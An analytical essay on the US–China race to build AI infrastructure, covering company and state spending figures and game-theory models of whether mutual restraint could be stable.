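# Can the US–China race to build AI infrastructure be stopped?

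## The two construction programmes and the argument that neither side can stop

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, networks and electricity supply that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States and China build far more of it than any other country, and both build more each year. In 2026 the four largest American builders expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on long-lasting assets, much of it for AI. Chinese companies will spend perhaps a fifth as much, backed by a government that plans computing as a national network, alongside water and electricity. Many people in politics and business have concluded that neither country can slow down, because the other would carry on. That conclusion rests on several claims about money, power and trust, some much easier to defend than others.

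### What the money buys

Most AI computation runs on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer. According to Kuehn and Chawla's *Behind the Billions*, a tray holds one or two accelerators, and a rack holds 8 to 18 trays and costs between $1.5 million and $4 million. A leading AI data centre can house up to 10,000 racks, so the equipment in a full one costs between $15 billion and $40 billion. The racks also need cooling, fast links to one another and to customers, and a very large supply of electricity. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, have therefore begun to invest in power generation and undersea cables.

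The chips wear out or go out of date long before the buildings do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, according to company remarks collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. So a builder has to replace its servers and networking equipment every few years just to maintain its computing capacity, and a decision to slow down would begin to affect that capacity fairly soon.

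### Why companies want more compute

Compute is computing power for AI, measured in chips, operations or electrical power. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training text, so doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of text takes about four times the compute.

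In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how language models improve with more compute. Prediction error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the error by only roughly 11%. The pattern held across many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate in advance how much a bigger cluster would reduce the error. Models with lower error also turned out to be better at useful work such as writing code. Better algorithms and better data lower the error too, but compute is the ingredient that money buys most directly.

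A lack of advanced chips has recently held back Chinese developers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Within weeks the start-up Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its competitor Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports both cases, citing Reuters. Moonshot's warning is a forecast by a company with an interest in easier rules, so it deserves some caution. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes the founder of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese lab, on the shortage of money: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

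Compute also limits how many customers a company can serve, because each answer from a model occupies chips for some time. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue over the year grew 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Some products are not yet profitable. Meta told investors that its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run, and that it expects cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold over the next year, making Muse profitable once revenue reaches scale.

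### How much each side spends

The usual measure is capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The four largest American spenders raised their planned spending during 2026, according to the guidance Fitzgerald compiled.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
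| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

Chittum gives the same October figures for Amazon and Microsoft, and *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the same range for Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the year's spending by five companies at up to $828 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect spending to rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars. Much of the future spending is already under contract. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big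 Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These totals overstate what America spends on AI at home. They cover each company's whole business, and Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that the company spent in the third quarter. They also include data centres abroad, such as Google's planned $15 billion hub in India.

China's spending is harder to estimate. The best estimate seems to be in *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group. Based on the plans of the large cloud and telecom companies, it projects AI capital expenditure of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, and $193 billion in 2027. Rhodium compares the 2026 figure with American data-centre investment of around $800 billion and puts the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American one. Data centres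 cost less to build in China, so the gap in working capacity may be narrower than the gap in dollars, but Chinese builders have trouble getting the best chips at any price.

Government plans add to the confusion. In June 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, points out that officials had projected the same sum in January 2025 and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, a fuller version of the June story, adds that the plan was still in early discussion and left out spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

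In July, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning body, gave a larger official figure. Computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). Spread evenly, that is 800 billion yuan a year, less than Rhodium expects companies to spend in 2026. Adding the official sum to the companies' budgets would therefore be a mistake. The two government figures probably overlap as well, because state telecom companies count as companies.

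### Who decides

In the United States, executives and boards set these budgets. Shareholders can sell their shares, and many did in October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value, and Amazon's fell roughly 7%. Both companies had issued their spending guidance before the falls, so the falls show that investors were displeased but are little evidence of whether they can change a budget. Shareholders have less say at Meta than elsewhere because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes. Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it raise money without diluting his majority.

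The US government affects these programmes through tax, permits and export controls, but it does not set their size. Export controls limit the sale of chips, chip-making tools and computing services abroad.

Authority in China is spread more widely. The NDRC and other national agencies draft the plans. Under the scheme Bloomberg described, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. Most of the money would come from sovereign debt and state investment funds. Provinces compete for projects. In August 2026, Inner Mongolia signed 13 projects worth a total of 136.1 billion yuan, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (央视) in *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). Tencent's capital expenditure in the second quarter rose 176% from a year earlier, according to the same report.

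Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are private companies, but the Chinese and US governments both put pressure on their spending decisions. ByteDance raised its 2026 budget by at least 25% and moved a larger share of it to Chinese chips, partly to reduce its political risk and partly because Beijing had called for it (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). After the US restrictions of November, Tencent considered moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers.

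### Some terms from game theory

The claim that neither side can stop is a claim in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *player* is anyone who makes such a decision. The players here are usually the two countries, a considerable simplification because many boards, ministries and provinces are involved. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, such as security, profit and the risk of an accident.

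Suppose that each country has two choices. Racing means building as fast as possible, and restraint means holding to a slower pace. Write *u*(own choice, rival's choice) for a country's payoff. Racing is a *dominant strategy* if it gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, which requires two things to be true at once:

- *u*(race, race) > *u*(restraint, race)
- *u*(race, restraint) > *u*(restraint, restraint)

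Few people dispute the first inequality if they think falling behind is dangerous. The second is a stronger claim because it implies that a country would keep racing even if it knew its rival had slowed down.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone. If racing is dominant for both countries, the only equilibrium is for both to race. Neither then has a reason to stop first, even though both might be better off under mutual restraint. Whether the real payoffs fit this model is an open question.

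### The argument

Set out in full, the case that the race cannot stop has five premises.

1. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.
2. The prize is large and goes mostly to the winner.
3. A side that slows down alone only hands over the lead.
4. State support removes the market's brake, so construction continues past the point where private investors would have stopped it.
5. Neither side could check or enforce an agreement to slow down.

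The conclusion is that the US and China have no way to slow down together without leaving at least one of them exposed if the other cheats.

JD Vance, the US vice-president, made a short version of this argument in May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that China might not pause, in which case Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". His answer combines the fear of slowing down alone with the belief that the winner would gain a very large advantage.

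Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has made a commercial version of the case. He told analysts in October 2026 that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". He cited a once-in-a-lifetime business opportunity and did not mention China. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in that quarter's remarks from Amazon or Google. Some of the pressure on American companies comes from one another and from their customers, and would remain if China stopped building.

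The following sections test each premise separately, but the premises are not fully independent. People who believe that racing is always the better choice usually expect the winner to take most of the prize. If the prize were smaller or more widely shared, a country might well prefer restraint as long as its rival held back too. Similarly, if inspection let each government detect cheating early and respond to it, a country would gain less by racing in secret, and the second inequality above might fail. The first premise therefore depends partly on the last, and someone who accepts that racing is the better choice today could still think that a workable system of checks would change that.

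## Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma: what the payoffs decide

How a country ranks four outcomes determines whether it does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists label the payoffs T (temptation) for racing alone, R (reward) for both holding back, P (punishment) for both racing, and S (the "sucker's payoff") for holding back alone. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

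| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

Racing is the dominant strategy if both P > S and T > R. The first condition holds in most published models of the AI race, at least over a wide range of assumptions, but the second holds in some and not in others.

### Four games and what they predict

Two players with two choices each can face only 12 distinct games if both are in the same position and neither ranks any two outcomes equally. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this classification to test how AI models behave in dangerous scenarios. Four of the 12 games matter most for two countries building compute.

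| Game | Ranking | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint |
| Trust dilemma (stag hunt) | R > T > P > S | Both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other gives way |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race, and neither wants an agreement |

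In a prisoner's dilemma, good information about the rival does not help. If Beijing knew for certain that American companies had stopped building data centres, it would still build. Restraint would hold only if something changed the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating. (Choices that countries or companies make again and again can lead elsewhere, as Fudenberg and Koh show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).)

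The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In this dilemma, each country wants to do what the other does, so reliable evidence that its rival is holding back is enough reason for it to hold back too. But both countries could still race out of mistrust, even though neither wanted to.

In a game of chicken, a mutual race is the worst outcome for both countries, and each hopes the other will give way. A government then gains by making its programme look impossible to stop, and long contracts for chips and power would help it do so. In deadlock, both countries prefer the race to any joint slowdown, so diplomats have little to negotiate.

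Scholars of arms races have never settled on one of these games. Dasdan points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026) that Robert Jervis used both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in his 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe. Dasdan leans towards the pessimistic reading of AI and rates it as less favourable for coordination than successful arms control cases on most of eight dimensions, but calls AI a prisoner's dilemma only where the payoffs are ranked as they are in that game.

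### An example with numbers

An example shows how a race can change from one game to another. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published model. Leaving risk aside, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races.

Now add a possible disaster, such as people losing control of a very capable AI system, which would cost both countries C. Its probability is 10% if one country races, 12% if both do, and zero if neither does. The expected payoffs become:

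- racing alone: T = 5 − 0.10C
- mutual restraint: R = 3
- a mutual race: P = 1 − 0.12C
- restraint against a racer: S = 0 − 0.10C

If the rival shows restraint, racing is better when 5 − 0.10C > 3, or C < 20. If the rival races, racing is better when 1 − 0.12C > −0.10C, which simplifies to 1 > 0.02C, or C < 50.

| C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | −0.2 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
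| 30 | 2 | 3 | −2.6 | −3 | Trust dilemma |
| 60 | −1 | 3 | −6.2 | −6 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 20 and a trust dilemma between 20 and 50. Above 50, a country would hold back even if its rival raced.

The gap between 20 and 50 exists because the second racer adds only two percentage points of danger. Once one country is racing, most of the risk is already present, and the other may as well compete for the prize. If a mutual race raised the probability of disaster to 20% instead, a country facing a racer would do better to hold back once C passed 10. The game would then be chicken for C between 10 and 20, and no value of C would produce a trust dilemma. The type of game therefore depends heavily on how much more dangerous two reckless programmes are than one.

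The example also shows how much trust a trust dilemma requires. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Restraint is the better choice if *q*(R − T) > (1 − *q*)(P − S). This requires *q* to be above 29% when C is 30, and above 85% when C is 21, just inside the trust dilemma. Two governments in a trust dilemma could therefore still race if neither was confident enough that the other would hold back.

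### From skimping on safety to mutual restraint

The early formal work assumed a race and examined how careful the racers would be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and that each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

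If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams feel only half as much enmity, both choose complete safety. If two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. The reason is easiest to see when every team's capability is public, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a strong motive to reduce safety.

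*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) later supported the finding about the number of developers, showing that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues explains why competitors skimp on safety, but it doesn't test whether mutual restraint could be stable. On its payoff scale, a disaster is worth 0 to a team, and at full enmity a rival's success is also worth 0, so no outcome can be worse than losing. The teams also have no option of agreeing to stay out of the race.

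In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of those who want to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every cognitive task. On that view, the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes this should also expect three dangers. A rival that saw the project coming would have reason to attack it, possibly at the risk of nuclear war. If the makers lost control of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, it would be a mortal threat to them too. And the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

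Given those dangers, they think mutual restraint is worth far more than racing alone. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (The table matches their description only if it lists the second country's payoff first.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever a country thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back. They therefore conclude that verification, or checking that each side keeps an agreement, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

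The argument depends heavily on the probability of losing control, on which Katzke and Futerman take no position. They give an example in which racing is the better choice. The US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not, and it thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would then build superintelligence, unless an agreement with inspections brought the chance of China building it below 10%. In this example, the two sides of the debate could agree about the dangers of the technology and still disagree about policy because they have different expectations of China.

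In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them twice. They ask readers to focus on how the payoffs rank, not on the exact numbers.

| Version | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
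|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a mutual race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision makes a mutual race look worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second makes racing alone and mutual restraint equally good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true if "dominant" means strictly dominant. But in the last row, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would still race.

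They could have reached a stronger result with their own premises. They deduct for the extra danger only when both countries race, although a country racing alone can also lose control of its systems. Even a small deduction for that would break the tie between racing alone and mutual restraint in favor of restraint, making the game a trust dilemma. They also argue that cooperation brings further benefits, any of which would have the same effect. They take no stand on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that case unrealistic, partly because a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

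### How dangerous racing would have to be

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reduced the question to one inequality. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. A country that holds back while its rival races still has some chance *x* of being first, somewhere below one half. If either country races, both pay a cost *c* for the extra risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

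(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

If *c* is larger, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. Suppose a cautious country would still win 30% of the time. Racing against it then raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, so restraint can be stable if the expected harm from racing is more than a fifth of the difference between coming first and coming second. Root (2026) also concluded in a related RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding risks such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

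In defense of racing, the writer Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, while building a superintelligence and "firing" it may be the same act. A state that kept its promise not to build one would have no way to retaliate against a rival that broke the same promise. Ash therefore thought restraint made sense only if the probability of disaster was well above 50%. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had similarly expected any arms-control agreement to be very unstable in a close race, because a few months' lead might be decisive and both sides would know it.

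Ash's figure of 50% seems too high. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post written in reply by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a disaster must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, the threshold is a probability of W/(W + D). That is 50% only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

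The author adds that the harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold. That is correct, but Ash's worry still applies to how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. With a 20% probability of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, and with losing as bad as winning is good, the post's model implies that a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is five times as bad, the figure rises to 71%. Although fear of losing does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, it makes much better verification necessary.

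### A model with four strategic worlds

The model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, brings these strands together and adds inequality between the two countries. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Each country either races or pauses, and four variables decide the result:

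- the *capability gap*, meaning how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard
- the *winner's advantage* W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* C, in units of the value of a safe win
- *technological uncertainty* σ, which makes the contest less predictable and a lead less reliable.

A country that races is faster but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses takes no risk. If *s* is a country's own chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.85 or 1) and *s*′ is its rival's, its expected payoff is

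Pr(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + Pr(lose) × [*s*′(1 − W) − (1 − *s*′)C].

Roussel and colleagues compare these payoffs and find four "worlds" with different stable outcomes. In *Preemption*, both countries race, and in *Safe Harmony*, both pause. In *Trust*, either of these outcomes is stable, so each country has to guess what the other will do. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

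The formulas in the paper's appendix give more exact borders, shown below for two equally capable countries under the three sets of assumptions that the paper charts.

| W | σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Even if the winner takes everything, a catastrophe need not be twice as bad as a win is good to make mutual restraint possible. Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. Greater uncertainty also makes it easier, because neither country can count on winning the race.

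The Trust world can disappear when one country is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. Both still race if C is below about 1.4. The result is Subversion if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and a mutual pause is the only stable outcome above 3.6. If the US had a clear lead, the main problem in this model would be persuading China that catching up was not worth the danger, and mutual mistrust would matter less.

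Some of the model's assumptions favour restraint. It assumes that a pause removes all danger and that a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first, so the "moratorium" is in effect a slower race with perfect safety. A real pause might only postpone the danger, and would then be worth less. However, the model assumes that the race stops when one side wins, which rules out a second accident by the loser. Including that possibility would probably strengthen the case for restraint.

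The 15% is less well supported than it looks. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. These surveys ask about advanced AI in general, but the model requires the *extra* risk from racing instead of pausing, which none of the cited surveys measures. A lower number would not overturn the conclusion, however. If the risk is 5% and the other assumptions in the table's first row stay the same, Preemption ends at a C of 2.9 and Safe Harmony begins at 5.2. The change is modest partly because the model ties speed to risk, so a racer who takes less risk also gains a smaller lead.

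### Nobody has measured the payoffs

In all of these results, which game is being played depends on how high the costs are. None of them is based on observations of how Washington or Beijing ranks the four outcomes. Verbal descriptions do not settle which game it is either. Cobben and colleagues had an AI model sort 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks, and 604 of them involved several parties with interacting choices. Each of the 604 fitted three different games on average. The model was instructed to be inclusive, so the average is probably on the high side, but it is still a reason to be cautious about claims that the AI race is obviously one game.

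Governments act on the danger they perceive. Abraham and colleagues emphasize shared beliefs, arguing that if both countries think the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks, they are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

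Roussel and colleagues believe that perceptions are moving towards restraint. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, with more than 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November. This is decent evidence of what the public and researchers think, especially in America, but much weaker evidence of what the few people who would make the decision think, and there is almost none for those in Beijing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control of AI, but its author admits not knowing how much weight to give it.

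There is also some evidence that competitors pay less attention to risk than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback if the player went on to win or tie. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

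Players often chose the unsafe option, even in the 90% group, and its frequency did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. The researchers found these two patterns in an exploratory analysis, after their original hypotheses failed. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hit both countries. Volunteers playing for a small reward are also very different from governments with intelligence services and months to think. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a higher C would produce restraint by itself. If leaders react mainly to what the rival just did, evidence of the rival's restraint may do more good than another warning about the risk.

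### A data centre is not a frontier model

The payoffs in these game-theory models describe a race for superintelligence or AGI. The two countries are also racing to build infrastructure, where the case for restraint is weaker because most of the danger comes from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and from what people do with them. The same data center might train such a model or answer routine questions from customers.

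Those customers change the payoffs, because a data centre earns money and supports other industries even if the rival has just as many. A mutual race in construction may therefore not be a bad outcome for either country. Suppose the payoff from a mutual race in the numerical example above is 4 before risk, instead of 1. As long as C is below about 8, both countries then prefer the mutual race to mutual restraint, and the game is a deadlock. If one sees data centres mainly as useful industrial plant with little added danger, deadlock is probably the most accurate description of the construction race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own model, which treats inventing AGI and spreading it through the economy as a single prize. They note that the US may care more about frontier models, and China more about widespread use.

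Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both will be everywhere. They argue that a superintelligence project would stand out, because with current methods it would need the very largest data centres, and that a country could give it up without dismantling the rest of its AI industry. They acknowledge that such a project could become harder to detect if developers learn to train these systems across many scattered sites or with far less compute. In their view, a government could accept limits on the most dangerous training and still want all the ordinary computing capacity it can get.

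The two races remain connected, because the capacity that serves customers today could train a dangerous model later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreement in which one side might secretly push ahead. In this model, as the supply of compute grows, the other side has less time to respond to a violation it discovers. Two countries that agreed to hold back on frontier models but kept building data centres at full speed would therefore need to detect cheating faster every year.

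## What winning would bring, and whether both countries seek it

The payoffs in all these games depend on how much a country gains by coming first, and supporters of racing usually think that gain is very large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's version of this view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A more careful version is that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom equated in 2014 with the ability to achieve "complete world domination". This prospect can drive a race between two countries only if such an advantage is possible and each country wants it or at least fears the other gaining it.

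### How a small lead could become dominance

AI is already speeding up AI research, since coding agents do much of the engineering at AI companies. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, uses an estimate that AI software has been improving as fast as if the available compute doubled every six months. Automating the research might make progress three to six times as fast. If only one country managed this, and its progress became four times as fast, its software gains in a year would be equivalent to eight doublings of compute, compared with two for its rival. If the two countries started level and the rival could copy nothing, the gap after a year would be equivalent to having 64 times as much compute.

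The next step in the argument is that better AI would give a country power over others. In his June 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The usual examples are a system that finds all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would leave the rival unable to retaliate.

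There is also an economic route, which requires no attack. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy that can turn its output directly into more labour, because AI systems and robots do the work. Its output Y then follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*),

where Y₀ is its starting size and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k*Y, so an economy that starts twice as large also grows twice as fast, and the gap keeps widening. Because the other countries could trade among themselves and grow as one bloc, the leader would need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought thinks a comparable rise could take the American share to about 70%.

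Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is probably the most detailed recent case for keeping the US ahead. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that more compute lets a company run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that AI models will increasingly help build their successors. It cites an estimate that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With tighter export controls, Anthropic thinks, the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic also argues that a government could field new hacking or autonomous targeting abilities "in weeks, not years", and that a comfortable lead would relieve the pressure to release models before testing them properly.

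Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls it recommends. The lead it describes falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. It warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and it expects the contest to continue. A country could reasonably want such a lead, but the loser would still keep a good deal, so the winner's advantage W in the model of Roussel and colleagues would be below 1.

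### Whether a lead would last

The most serious economic objection to the idea of a decisive advantage is that a rival could copy the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Believers in a decisive advantage tend to assume that at some level, a country will be able to dominate rivals just one level below. If progress is more continuous, a country would need to be several levels ahead to dominate. A rival that stole a model's weights, or parameters, could close that gap almost at once. The technology executive Alvin Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

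Anthropic's own account supports this objection. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close behind by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). It believes governments can close these routes. Forethought is less confident, noting that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it easier for others to build similar systems. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, where local factories would use it to make new products. Forethought therefore concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

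The estimated lead depends heavily on how much is copied. For the model's fastest self-improvement case, Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts towards the overall quality of a country's AI, and that a quarter of the resulting lead survives imitation. These assumptions reduce the gap after one year from 64-fold to about 1.7-fold.

Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations of two competing economies, with widely varying assumptions. In around 20% of them, the economies returned to parity, and in about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich after 20 years. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. In about five-eighths of the runs, the leader's technological advantage reinforced itself, even after accounting for copying by the other economy. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

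In the model, a longer head start made the final gap larger but did little to change which economies converged. So whether a lead reinforces itself seems to matter much more than whether it is three months or two years long. Even in the self-reinforcing cases, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear. The model leaves out alliances and accidents, and a decade would give a rival plenty of time to use diplomacy and force.

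Armed forces may also be slow to turn better models into better weapons. Graylin says certifying a model for sensitive American military use can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing when armies take years to absorb the technology.

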